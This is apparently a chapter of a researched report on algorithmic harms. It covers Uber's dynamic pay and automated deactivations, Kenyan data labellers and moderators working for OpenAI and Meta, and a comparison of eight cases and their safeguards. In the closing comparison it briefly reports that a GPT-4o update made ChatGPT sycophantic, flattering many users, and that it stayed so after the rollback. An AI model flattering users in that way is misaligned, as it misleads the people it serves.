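The ride-hailing company Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, so Dutch courts and the regulator that fined the Dutch tax authority also handle many of its disputes with drivers. Uber relies on algorithmic management, meaning that its software offers drivers each trip, sets their pay and can suspend their accounts. Drivers see little of how the software makes these decisions, and some have used data protection law to find out.

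### From a fixed commission to two separate prices

When Uber launched in Britain, the fare depended on a trip's distance and duration, and Uber kept a fixed percentage, at first 20% and later 25%. Drivers could work out Uber's share from the fare, and they earned more whenever Uber charged passengers more. In 2020, Uber began to fix prices before each trip instead, according to Worker Info Exchange International's *Has Uber's dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?*, a campaign page for a lawsuit against the company.

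The larger change came in early 2023, when Uber introduced "dynamic pricing" in London. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) explains that software now calculates the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. It uses the route, the time, the chance that someone will cancel, and other factors that Uber does not disclose. Drivers see what they will earn before they accept a trip, but not what the passenger pays, and Uber forbids them to ask. Around the end of 2024, the app began to show Uber's average share for the week, but not its share for individual trips.

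The following illustration uses invented numbers. A driver accepts three trips and sees an offer of £15 each time.

| Trip | Passenger pays | Driver receives | Uber keeps | Uber's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £20 | £15 | £5 | 25% |
| B | £28 | £15 | £13 | 46% |
| C | £12 | £15 | −£3 | −25% |
| All three | £60 | £45 | £15 | 25% |

Under the old rule, the driver would have received £21 for trip B. Now all three trips look the same to him, and the weekly average matches the old commission.

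### What drivers' own records show

People in Britain can ask a company for the data it holds on them. Binns and colleagues at the University of Oxford worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that makes these requests for drivers, to analyse over 1.5 million trips by 258 UK drivers between 2016 and 2024. The records came from Uber's own systems, so they are much better evidence than drivers' memories or screenshots.

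Hourly pay depends heavily on which hours count as work. Uber counts the time from accepting a trip to dropping off the passenger. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court upheld a wider definition that includes time spent logged in and waiting for an offer. The table compares pay in the years before and after dynamic pricing. The figures are adjusted for inflation but do not deduct fuel, insurance and other vehicle costs.

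| Average pay per hour | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's definition | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |
| Including waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |

Most of the fall therefore came from longer waits. The two measures imply that drivers spent roughly 60% of their logged-in time on trips or on the way to them before the change, and 53% after it. The smaller of the two falls may be close to zero, because the study adjusts for inflation with the Retail Prices Index, which usually rises faster than Britain's official measure.

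The averages also include people who joined after the change and earned more than established drivers. Of 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more.

Uber's share of the fare began to vary much more from trip to trip. It still averaged 25% across trips, but the median rose to 29%. Uber took more than half the fare on some trips, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. It tended to take a larger share of expensive fares, so an average across trips can understate its share of the total. If Uber keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, its average share is 25%, but it keeps £17 of the £50, or 34%. Binns and colleagues found that what Uber kept after paying the driver rose 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70 for each hour on a trip. The earlier figure is an imperfect baseline because it covers January 2020 to February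 2022, which includes the pandemic.

Pay also became harder to predict. A statistical model trained on trips from 2022 could not predict pay in 2023, but one trained on 2023 trips predicted 2024 pay well. Much of what experienced drivers knew about which trips were worth taking probably became outdated, and they could relearn it as long as Uber didn't change the system again.

The drivers in the study had signed up with a campaigning organisation and may have had more trouble than most of Uber's roughly 100,000 UK drivers. The study also lacks data on Uber's share for the year just before dynamic pricing. Binns and colleagues could not separate the effect of the new pricing from that of other changes, such as an influx of drivers, which by itself would make drivers wait longer for work. Uber has some responsibility for longer waits too, since it decides how many drivers to admit and doesn't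 pay them for waiting time.

### American research and Uber's reply

American researchers have reached similar conclusions about Uber's share. The FairFare project worked with a drivers' union in Colorado to collect records of about 76,000 trips from 45 drivers. Len Sherman of Columbia Business School estimated in 2025 that Uber's share of US fares had risen from about 32% in 2022 to over 42% by the end of 2024. Part of Uber's share pays for commercial insurance, which is expensive in the United States, so not all of it is profit. The estimates also come from small or self-selected groups of drivers.

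Uber replies that very high shares disappear when averaged over a week, and that its share has "remained stable for many years". The Oxford average of 25% gives this some support. The company also says that dynamic pricing matches the supply of drivers to demand. A higher price on a rainy evening brings out more drivers and puts off some passengers, so those who most want a car wait less. Juan Camilo Castillo, an economist who studied Uber in Houston, estimated that such "surge" pricing made passengers better off by about 3.6% of revenue and drivers worse off by about 1%. Faster pickups are a good argument for changing prices. But surge pricing worked for years with a fixed commission, so it gives Uber little reason to hide how it divides each fare.

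Uber's best argument is that drivers can log in when they like, which few other jobs allow. Keith Chen and colleagues (2019), one of whom worked for Uber, estimated that American drivers gained more than twice as much from this arrangement as they would from a less flexible one, but their data came from before Uber separated fares from pay. Flexibility is also worth less to someone who must stay logged in for 60 hours a week to pay the rent.

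### Deactivation by software

When Uber deactivates a driver's account, the driver loses that income at once. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for leaving these decisions to software between 2018 and 2022 and not telling drivers enough about it. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

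Uber's systems looked for signs of fraud, such as unnecessary detours or accepting trips without intending to complete them, and temporarily suspended the drivers they flagged. The regulator found that software also permanently removed some drivers with low customer ratings. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber says that it never automated permanent deactivation, that most suspensions were brief, and that it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That number excludes drivers suspended over suspected fraud, so it is a poor measure of how many people the case concerns. The regulator says the violations have stopped, and Uber has appealed.

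As in welfare offices, fraud flags can be wrong because most drivers are honest. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared. The survey was small and relied on workers' own accounts, but it suggests that mistakes are common enough that workers need a quick way to appeal.

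Drivers have won several cases in Amsterdam. In April 2021 a court there ordered Uber to reinstate drivers an algorithm had dismissed (UK Human Rights Blog, *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm*, 2021). Uber had not contested the case, so the court ruled without hearing its defence.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that drivers were entitled to learn the logic behind Uber's automated decisions and, if they objected, to have a person review the decisions. These decisions included assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers, scoring them for fraud and deactivating them, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands*. The court also held that Uber could not use trade secrets as a reason to withhold relevant information, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data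 protection rights* (2023).

Six months after drivers won the right to an explanation, a court found that Uber had still not properly explained its dismissal of two drivers, one from Britain and one from Portugal. It ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay. Few drivers could have pursued the case without an organisation's support.

### When algorithmic pay is exploitation

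Lower pay alone is not exploitation. A student who drives on Friday nights, and can easily switch apps or stop, may dislike dynamic pricing without being trapped by it. A driver who borrowed money for a car must keep up the repayments even if pay falls. An immigrant may be unable to find other work because employers don't recognise her qualifications, and someone without permission to work may rent another person's account and be afraid to complain. One driver told Binns and colleagues that drivers had agreed to dynamic pricing "because we do not have any other option". The study recorded drivers' ages and sexes but not their debts or immigration status, so its data can't show how many are in these situations.

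Some platform workers clearly have very poor alternatives. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a survey of about 1,000 workers in Paris and Bordeaux, where most delivery platforms treat workers as self-employed. Respondents earned less than €4 an hour after expenses, and over half had lacked the money to eat properly for at least one whole day in the previous year. People seldom stay in such work if they have a better choice. These figures are not for Uber's drivers, whose pay in the Oxford study was much higher.

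The most serious allegation is that Uber's software learns how little each driver will accept and offers that. If so, the drivers who most need money would tend to get the worst offers, which would be a very direct form of exploitation. A driver makes this claim in the Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*. Uber's chief executive told investors in 2024 that the company was working on "targeting of different trips to different drivers based on their preferences". That could mean offering airport trips to drivers who like them, and it doesn't show that Uber pays two drivers differently for the same trip. In the Oxford data, drivers whose pay held up accepted slightly more offers than those whose pay fell. If the allegation were true, they would be expected to accept fewer, but the difference was small.

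A Dutch court may eventually settle the question. Worker Info Exchange, which supplied the data for the Oxford study, filed a collective claim in September 2026 that relates to about 241,000 drivers. MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers* (2026) reports that the claim alleges Uber unlawfully profiled them to set pay and allocate work, and that Uber categorically rejects this. TaxiPoint's *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* puts the alleged loss at £5,300 a year for a UK driver. The Oxford figures imply that loss for a driver logged in about 32 hours a week, but only if dynamic pricing caused the whole fall in pay.

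Even without personalised pay, Uber's drivers have an unusually bad combination of terms. They mostly bear the cost of quiet hours themselves, and they can only accept or decline an offer, without seeing what the passenger pays or bargaining over the formula. Most employees don't know what their employer charges customers either, but they get paid during quiet hours. An independent business bears the cost of quiet hours, but it can set its own prices. Uber's terms seem unfair to any driver, and they become exploitation when Uber profits from drivers who can't afford to leave.

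### Employment status and the EU directive

App workers who do similarly insecure work can have very different rights, depending largely on whether the law treats them as employees. The 2021 Supreme Court ruling gave British Uber drivers the minimum wage and holiday pay, but Uber still doesn't pay them for waiting. In the Netherlands, a lower court found that Uber drivers were employees, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected that status for them as a group in January 2026 (Eurofound, *Uber ruling*, 2026). In June, however, an Amsterdam appeal court ruled that Temper, an app for short shifts in restaurants, shops and warehouses, is legally a temp agency, so its workers may be owed back pay (Gore-Langton, *Temper gig workers could be owed back pay after ruling*, 2026).

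The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 should make such cases easier to win. If a platform controls someone's work, the law will presume that person is an employee unless the company proves otherwise. Platforms must also tell workers how automated systems evaluate them, let them contest important decisions, and have a human decide whether to suspend or dismiss them. A human who only approves the software's decision would add little protection, as the Dutch childcare benefit cases showed.

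Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and all but four missed the deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026). The four are apparently Italy, Slovakia, Estonia and Lithuania, which are listed with *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft by the start of December. The Czech Republic expects its main rules to take effect in January 2027, according to *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (Szabová, 2026).

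Until a country writes the directive into national law, drivers there generally can't enforce it against a private company, though they can still use data protection law. The directive doesn't cap Uber's share of fares, and it doesn't apply in Britain, where the drivers in the Oxford study work.

### American laws and the global treaty

American states mostly regulate pay and disclosure without making drivers employees. A Colorado law, which FairFare's data helped shape, requires platforms to tell drivers the fare, distance and direction of a trip before they accept it. California guarantees drivers 120% of the minimum wage, but only for the time between accepting a trip and completing it. Minnesota sets minimum rates for each mile and minute driven with a passenger. None of these rules fully addresses the unpaid time drivers spend waiting for trips.

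New York City's minimum pay rates for drivers take waiting time into account, rising when drivers spend more of their time without passengers. In 2024 Uber and Lyft responded by locking some drivers out of their apps at quiet times. This partly supports Uber's argument about flexibility, since a company that must pay for waiting will limit who can wait. But drivers who are locked out can look for other work, whereas drivers who wait unpaid may lose the same hours without knowing in advance that they will.

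The International Labour Organization, the UN agency for work, adopted the first global treaty on platform work on 12 June 2026. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO adopts landmark treaty on gig work* (2026). The treaty, Convention No. 193, addresses pay, safety, social security and algorithmic management. It applies to platform workers whatever their employment status, according to Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No. 193* (2026), so a company can't avoid it by calling drivers self-employed. It also covers data workers hired through platforms, according to Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026*. But the convention binds only the countries that ratify it, and governments that voted for it don't have to ratify it.

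## Kenyan workers who label data and moderate content

Some of the people in Nairobi who reviewed Facebook posts for Meta allege that they took the job without knowing even roughly what it involved. Others labelled text for OpenAI so that ChatGPT could learn to block it. Both groups spent their shifts on material depicting murder, torture and child abuse. The filters that protect users depend partly on this work, which may have injured the people who did it.

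### Why a filter needs people

Somebody has to read and label the examples that a classifier learns from. OpenAI needed such labels in 2021 because GPT-3, ChatGPT's predecessor, had been trained on a huge amount of internet text and was prone to violent and racist remarks. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME investigation, reports that even hundreds of people would have needed decades to check all that text by hand. It was much cheaper to have a few dozen people label tens of thousands of passages and train a classifier on the results. OpenAI built the classifier into ChatGPT and used the work to help clean its training data.

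People also rate chatbots' answers and decide cases the rules don't cover. One labeller asked OpenAI whether a story counted as sexual violence if the victim's consent became ambiguous partway through.

Language models can now do much of this sorting. Moore and colleagues, for example, used one to label the chat logs of people with delusions. This should spare people a lot of routine exposure, but humans still have to check a sample of the labels, and they probably get the unclear cases.

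### Sama's work for OpenAI

In late 2021, OpenAI signed three contracts, worth about $200,000 in total, with Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm that called itself an "ethical AI" company and had a large office in Nairobi. Around three dozen workers labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. TIME reporter Billy Perrigo interviewed four of them and saw payslips and internal documents. Sama disputes parts of his account.

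| | Workers and documents | Sama |
|---|---|---|
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; two workers offered only group sessions | Individual and group sessions, available at any time |

The two sides nearly agree on the lowest pay, though Sama would not say which jobs paid near the top of its range. They disagree more about the workload. At 250 passages a shift, a worker would have about two minutes for each, and some passages were longer than 1,000 words.

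All four workers who agreed to speak to a journalist said the job had mentally scarred them, and one had recurring visions of a scene he had read. Their accounts can't show how common such injuries were among other workers.

OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work, six to nine times what the workers took home. Sama says this also had to cover offices, benefits and supervisors, which is reasonable. But $200,000 at that rate buys only 16,000 hours of work, so paying every worker an extra $2 an hour would have cost roughly $32,000 before tax. That would have at least doubled most workers' take-home pay. OpenAI could have afforded it, since it was discussing a valuation of $29 billion when the investigation appeared.

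In February 2022, Sama began collecting sexual and violent images for a separate OpenAI project. It delivered 1,400, some categorised as child sexual abuse. OpenAI says it never meant to ask for such material and did not open it. All of Sama's work for OpenAI ended early. Sama says it cancelled the work because the instructions had come to include illegal content, but its employees say managers told them the reason was bad publicity from an earlier TIME article about Sama's work for Facebook.

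Most of the workers moved to other projects and lost their bonus for explicit content, which had added about $70 a month to their basic salary of $170. Others lost their jobs.

### The diagnoses of post-traumatic stress disorder

Sama also moderated Facebook content for much of Africa from its Nairobi office, recruiting in several countries. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes a former university science teacher who, within weeks of starting, saw his friends' faces in the content he was moderating.

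Daniel Motaung came from South Africa in 2019 to take one of these jobs. His lawsuit alleges that Sama's advertisements used terms such as "call centre agents" and gave no warning about disturbing content. He was later diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and severe depression, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta & Sama lawsuit (re poor working conditions & human trafficking, Kenya)*. Sama fired him soon after he tried to form a union. The company denies his allegations and says it fired him for bullying and coercing colleagues.

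In a second lawsuit, 185 former moderators made much larger medical claims. The Guardian reported in December 2024 that Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, had assessed the 144 moderators who volunteered. He diagnosed PTSD in every one, along with anxiety and depression, and rated the PTSD as severe or worse in 81% of cases. The moderators' side filed his reports with the court well over a year after Sama stopped moderating for Meta.

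The 100% rate is suspiciously high. Kanyanya examined volunteers who were suing and had no comparison group, and Meta's lawyers have not yet tested the reports at trial. Some moderators came from countries at war and could have had other sources of trauma. Losing a job can also cause anxiety and depression.

Still, the diagnoses are hard to dismiss altogether. The standard American manual of psychiatric diagnosis generally excludes trauma from watching a screen, unless the person was watching for work. Ruth Spence and colleagues also found moderate to severe psychological distress in more than a quarter of the 213 content moderators they surveyed, and those who saw disturbing material more often were more distressed. That share is far below 100%, but it is probably a better guide to moderators in general. The Nairobi group may have seen worse material and had less support. Their lawyers told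 the court that their medical cover was capped at 50,000 shillings (roughly $400), according to Kiprono, a Nairobi journalist.

In 2020 Facebook agreed to a $52 million settlement for such injuries with more than 11,000 moderators in the United States, who also worked for contractors. Each was due at least $1,000, and those with a diagnosis could claim more.

### Whether moderators can sue Meta in Kenya

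Meta has argued that Kenyan courts have no power over a company that isn't registered in Kenya. It also says it never employed the moderators.

The first argument has failed repeatedly. Kenya's labour court ruled in February 2023 that Motaung could sue Meta there, and ruled the same way in the larger case that April. Meta lost its appeals in September 2024. ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court* puts the larger group's claim at $1.6 billion. That is over $8 million per person, so it is a poor guide to what a court might award. Meta then asked to pause the case while it went to the Supreme Court, but a judge refused, according to Mwananchi.

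The courts have only touched on the second argument. In June 2023, Judge Byram Ongaya held in an interim ruling that Facebook was the moderators' "true employer", according to *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023) by Foxglove, a British non-profit that supports the moderators. By then Sama had declared about 260 of the moderators redundant as Meta switched contractors. Ongaya temporarily restored their jobs and ordered Meta to provide psychiatric and psychological care, according to *Trauma Experienced by Staff at Nairobi Facebook Hub recognised in Legal Ruling*.

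Meta did not pay the moderators' wages despite the order, and in December 2023 another judge ruled that this was not deliberate contempt of court, according to DW's *Kenya* (2023). Settlement talks had already collapsed because the moderators thought the offer was too low.

The moderators also allege that Majorel, the new contractor, refused to hire anyone who had worked for Sama, and that Meta told it to. No court has decided whether this happened.

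In February 2026 the labour court postponed its rulings in both cases, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya* (2026). In April, nearly four years after Motaung sued, the court refused Sama's request to dismiss his amended claim and told both companies to respond, according to Capital FM's *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026). The moderators' lawyer said full hearings could now go ahead. Another 30 former moderators have since filed a claim for 3.6 billion shillings (about $28 million), according to Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*.

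### What surveys of data workers find

Secrecy makes data workers hard to survey. Equidem, a labour rights group, interviewed 113 data labellers and moderators in several countries for its 2025 report *Scroll. Click. Suffer.* and recorded more than 60 cases of serious harm to mental health. In Kenya, 68 of the 110 people it approached refused to talk, as did 75 of 105 in Colombia. Most feared breaking the non-disclosure agreements they had signed. These refusals could bias the results in either direction, because the people who speak may have worse experiences than average, or the most frightened may stay silent.

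A confidentiality clause has a legitimate use, since moderators see users' private posts. But a clause so broad that workers are afraid to describe their own symptoms mostly protects the company. It may also keep workers from talking to a doctor or lawyer, even where the law allows it.

Insecure contracts are common in rich countries too. The Communications Workers of America union and the campaign group TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers in 2025. Their median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or about $22,600 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance, and only 23% had health insurance from their employer. The sample was small and came partly through a union, so these figures are rough.

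### Expert data work in the United States

As models have improved, AI companies have needed fewer people for simple tasks, such as recognising swear words, and more with specialist knowledge. They now pay doctors, lawyers, programmers and scientists to write difficult questions and grade the answers. Mercor, one of the largest brokers of this work, said in 2025 that it paid its contractors over $85 an hour on average. That is more than 40 times the hourly take-home pay of Sama's best-paid labellers on the OpenAI project, according to TIME's figures.

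Higher pay has not prevented disputes. WIRED reported in September 2025 that GlobalLogic, a contractor, had laid off more than 200 people who rated and edited answers from Google's AI products. Many had advanced degrees. GlobalLogic paid its direct hires $28 to $32 an hour, while others doing similar work through another contractor earned $18 to $22. Some workers believed the company was punishing them for complaining about pay and conditions. Google replied that the workers were employed by GlobalLogic or its subcontractors, much the same answer Meta gave in Nairobi.

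Workers have also sued the data firms Scale AI and Surge AI in California, alleging that the companies wrongly classed them as independent contractors to avoid paying what employees are due. In another suit against Scale AI, contractors allege psychological injury from disturbing material.

A lawyer who grades AI answers in the evenings can usually quit, and most of these disputes are about wages rather than exploitation. The lawsuit over disturbing material is more like the Kenyan cases.

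### Whether pay above local rates can be exploitation

Sama's late founder, Leila Janah, argued that paying much more than the going rate would "distort local labor markets". There is decent evidence that Sama's ordinary work helped people. In a randomised trial of its Nairobi programme, economists from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that applicants offered training and a job referral later earned more than others. Some workers on the OpenAI project objected when Sama cancelled it to protect them. One recalled telling managers that "for us, it was a way to provide for our families".

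The pay on that project was not obviously above local rates, though. Sama's most junior labellers, whose work included reading about child abuse, took home $1.32 to $1.44 an hour after tax. The minimum wage for receptionists in Nairobi at the time was $1.52 an hour before tax, so the pay was roughly the same.

A job can also be someone's best option and still be exploitative, because people will accept bad terms when their alternatives are worse. The comparison with local wages shows that the worker gained something, which is important, but not that the terms were fair.

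Whether the moderators were exploited depends largely on what Sama told them. If they knew what they would see, could leave easily and had proper treatment, low pay alone would make a fairly weak case for exploitation. If Sama hid the nature of the job from people it brought from abroad, they never made the informed choice that the defence relies on. By the time they found out, they were in a foreign city with families depending on the money. Motaung's allegations, if true, clearly describe exploitation. The case that the OpenAI labellers were exploited is less clear, and rests mainly on how little it would have cost to pay and treat them better.

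### Who is responsible when the contractor closes

OpenAI says Sama was responsible for the labellers' pay and mental health care. It also says it understood that workers could have individual counselling, could refuse tasks without penalty, and had limits on their exposure. If the workers' account is right, OpenAI did not check very carefully whether these protections were in place. Meta says it requires its contractors to provide industry-leading pay and support.

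Yet Meta seems to have controlled much of the moderators' daily work. Motaung's lawyers argue that Sama acted as Meta's agent, because its staff used Facebook's internal systems and Meta's software tracked their screen time and movements. If Meta could monitor moderators this closely, it could also find out whether they were seeing a counsellor.

Sama stopped moderating content in 2023 but kept labelling data for Meta. In April 2026, after Meta ended that contract, Sama announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi (Capital FM, *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit*, 2026). It began to liquidate in November (Perrigo, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, 2026). If the courts hold that Sama alone employed the moderators, the moderators may win against a company with little left to pay them. The families suing Character.AI faced a similar problem,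 but here Meta, the far richer company that hired Sama, is still in business.

Voluntary codes would not have solved this. Sama was a certified B Corporation, a label for companies that meet certain social standards, and OpenAI belonged to the Partnership on AI, a coalition that had warned about data workers' conditions. A code might work better if it required clients to publish what they pay per hour, how much of that reaches the worker, and how many workers use counselling. Showing images in greyscale is also cheap, and researchers at Google found in 2019 that it improved reviewers' mood somewhat, though it doesn't help those reviewing text.

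### Kenyan and European law

Two Kenyan rulings in 2026 may help outsourced workers. In July, the Court of Appeal held that employers can't use repeated short contracts to deny people the rights of permanent staff, according to *Court of Appeal Delivers Major Win for Casual Workers* (Kamau, 2026). Another ruling lets outsourced workers join unions and benefit from collective agreements, according to *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers* (Omelo and Nyarianya). Neither ruling concerns data workers or settles whether a foreign client is liable.

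A bill introduced in Kenya's Senate in 2024 would make the outsourcing firm, rather than its client, responsible for workers' claims. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, argues that the government wants outsourcing jobs so badly that it has effectively taken Meta's side. The government has reason to fear losing those jobs. Scale AI's labelling platform, Remotasks, abruptly left Kenya in 2024, and Meta had already moved moderation work to Ghana, where workers soon reported similar injuries. But protecting the client from these claims would take away the moderators' best chance of compensation, and it wouldn't stop the next company from leaving.

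Moving the work may also weaken later claims. Gathimba notes that in a separate case about hate speech on Facebook during Ethiopia's civil war, the High Court based its jurisdiction over Meta on the moderation centre in Nairobi. Sama stopped that work three months after the claimants filed, so people with newer complaints may find it harder to establish the same link.

A law that binds the client wherever the work is done would avoid this, because Meta can leave Nairobi much more easily than it can leave Europe. The European Union adopted such a law in 2024, the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive. It requires large companies to look for and act on human rights abuses among their suppliers. The EU weakened it before it took effect, arguing that it burdened business.

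| | As adopted in 2024 | After the 2025–2026 changes |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | Over 1,000 employees and €450 million turnover | Over 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion turnover |
| Foreign companies covered | Over €450 million turnover in the EU | Over €1.5 billion turnover in the EU |
| First companies must comply | July 2027 | July 2029 |
| EU-wide rule letting victims claim damages | Yes | No |

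Meta is easily large enough to remain covered. The loss of the damages rule matters more to the moderators, since regulators can still fine a company but an injured worker has to rely on national law. A 2017 French law lets victims seek damages. It applies to Teleperformance, the French company that bought Majorel in 2023, but would not cover Meta.

### What workers' associations can do

In May 2023, more than 150 people who had worked on content for Meta, OpenAI and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, voted in Nairobi to form the African Content Moderators Union. Richard Mathenge, one of the organisers, had worked on Sama's OpenAI project. Kenyan labellers set up a separate Data Labelers Association in 2025, and moderators' unions from several countries formed a global alliance the same year.

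The moderators' union worked with Personaldata.io, a Swiss non-profit, to map the supply chain from workers in 39 African countries through contractors to clients such as Meta, OpenAI and Samsung, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Regulators had not produced such a map. Workers need to know who the client is before they can sue it or ask it for better terms.

Bargaining is harder because the client can end the contract, which is a problem even where unions are well established. Telus, a Canadian contractor, laid off 2,062 people who moderated content for Meta in Barcelona in 2025 after losing the contract. The main unions agreed to a redundancy package, but a smaller one is suing both companies, alleging that the layoffs were retaliation because more than half of the workers had begun legal action over pay discrimination, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish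 lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). An association confined to one city can do little about a lost contract. The global alliance might help if moderators in the city that gets the work next ask for the same terms, and the International Labour Organization's new convention would help wherever governments ratify it.

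## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The Kenyan moderators have their employers' assurances and an interim court order for psychiatric care, but so far they have received no compensation. In most of the other cases, too, some protection exists, but it works less well when someone tests it, and few of the people it failed have received anything.

### The eight cases compared

This table answers the four safeguard questions for each case as of early December 2026.

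| Case | Does protection exist? | Does it work when tested? | Is it enforced? | Is there a remedy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI and children | Yes | Poorly before the 2025 ban | Not yet | For some families |
| ChatGPT and suicide | Yes | Partly | Not yet | Not yet |
| GPT-4o and delusions | Partly | Depends on the model | No | Not yet |
| Grok and sexual images | Yes | Partly | Not yet | Removal, rarely money |
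| Fraud against older people | Yes | Partly | In Britain | In Britain, for most bank transfers |
| Dutch welfare checks | Yes | In Amsterdam | Partly | Yes, but slow |
| Uber drivers | Partly | Poorly | Yes, but late | For a few drivers |
| Kenyan data workers | Mostly on paper | Unknown | Barely | Not yet |

Some of these verdicts are close. ChatGPT generally refused to give teenagers instructions for suicide, so someone who cares mainly about refusals could fairly say it passed. But its crisis referrals and parental alerts did much worse, and the failure of the alerts counts heavily because they are the only one of these protections that brings in another person.

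Uber's fine is the largest penalty in any of the eight cases, but it came roughly four years after the conduct it punished, and Uber has appealed. No court or regulator has yet decided whether Uber's dynamic pay is lawful.

The Dutch remedy is hard to rate. Tens of thousands of parents are entitled to compensation, but the agency that handles it has missed most of its court deadlines, so parents who are still waiting may think a "yes" rating is too generous.

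Only two of the cases, Dutch welfare and British bank fraud, have led to payments to large numbers of victims. In both, it was clear who had to pay, and the payer (a government or a bank) had the money. Character.AI and Sama may not have enough money left to pay.

### How long protection took

The next table measures each delay from the best-known harm in that case. Earlier harms may have occurred, so the true delays could be longer. The table omits fraud because these scams predate AI, and Britain's refund rule applies whether or not the scammer used AI.

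| Case | Start of the count | First notable change | First binding rule or order | What set off the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | February 2024, Setzer's death | October 2025, end of open-ended chat for minors (20 months) | November 2025, New York's law (21 months) | Lawsuits and regulators |
| ChatGPT and suicide | April 2025, Raine's death | September 2025, parental alerts (5 months) | None that clearly applies | A lawsuit |
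| GPT-4o | 25 April 2025, sycophantic update | 28 April 2025, rollback (3 days) | None that clearly applies | Faults seen after release |
| Grok | 31 December 2025, surge of images | 8 January 2026, limit to paying users (8 days) | February 2026, UK offence for users (5 weeks); December 2026, EU ban for toolmakers (11 months) | Public outcry |
| Dutch childcare benefits | 2013, risk model introduced | 2020, end of the model (7 years) | October 2019, softer repayment rule (6 years) | Courts and official investigations |
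| Uber | Early 2023, dynamic pricing in London | About the end of 2024, weekly share shown (almost 2 years) | None on dynamic pay in Britain | Unclear |
| Kenyan moderators | 2019, Motaung's recruitment | None established | June 2023, interim order for care (4 years) | A lawsuit |

Companies responded fastest when anyone could see the harm. Grok posted its images on a public network, and OpenAI's update made ChatGPT flatter a huge number of people at once. Setzer's chats were private, and the public learned of them only when his mother sued, eight months after he died. Character.AI added a pop-up with a crisis line around that time but took another year to close open-ended chat to minors.

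The quick changes were also shallow. xAI's first step was to charge for the feature, and GPT-4o was still sycophantic after the rollback.

Amsterdam is the clearest example of an organisation that gave up a harmful system because of tests it had planned. It did so within six months of starting the pilot and, as a city government, had no customers to lose. In the other cases, the pressure to change mostly came from outside the organisation or after the harm had begun.

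Binding rules can take effect quickly if legislators have already written them. Britain's offence came into force five weeks after the surge of Grok images because Parliament had passed it the year before.

### Meta's settlement as a test of liability

Lawsuits seem to have prompted several of these changes, but the chatbot cases are too recent to show what liability can achieve. A social media case that has gone further began in 2023, when a group of US states sued Meta, alleging that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to make children use them compulsively and had misled families about the risks. The trial began on 18 August 2026, and Meta settled eight days later, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

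Under the deal, teenagers get a default limit of two hours a day across both apps and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift. Meta must also hide like counts, improve its age checks and open its records to an independent auditor. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) stresses that these limits are legally binding, whereas a company can change its own policies. Most of them last ten years, though the daily limit and overnight block may last only five.

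The timing suggests liability mattered. In June the judge had refused to throw out the states' claims, and the four states at trial were seeking roughly $200 billion, according to AEI. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, quote James Steyer, head of Common Sense Media, calling the deal "proof that the prospect of paying real money works". Steyer also credits a bill pending in California, so the trial may not have been the only reason.

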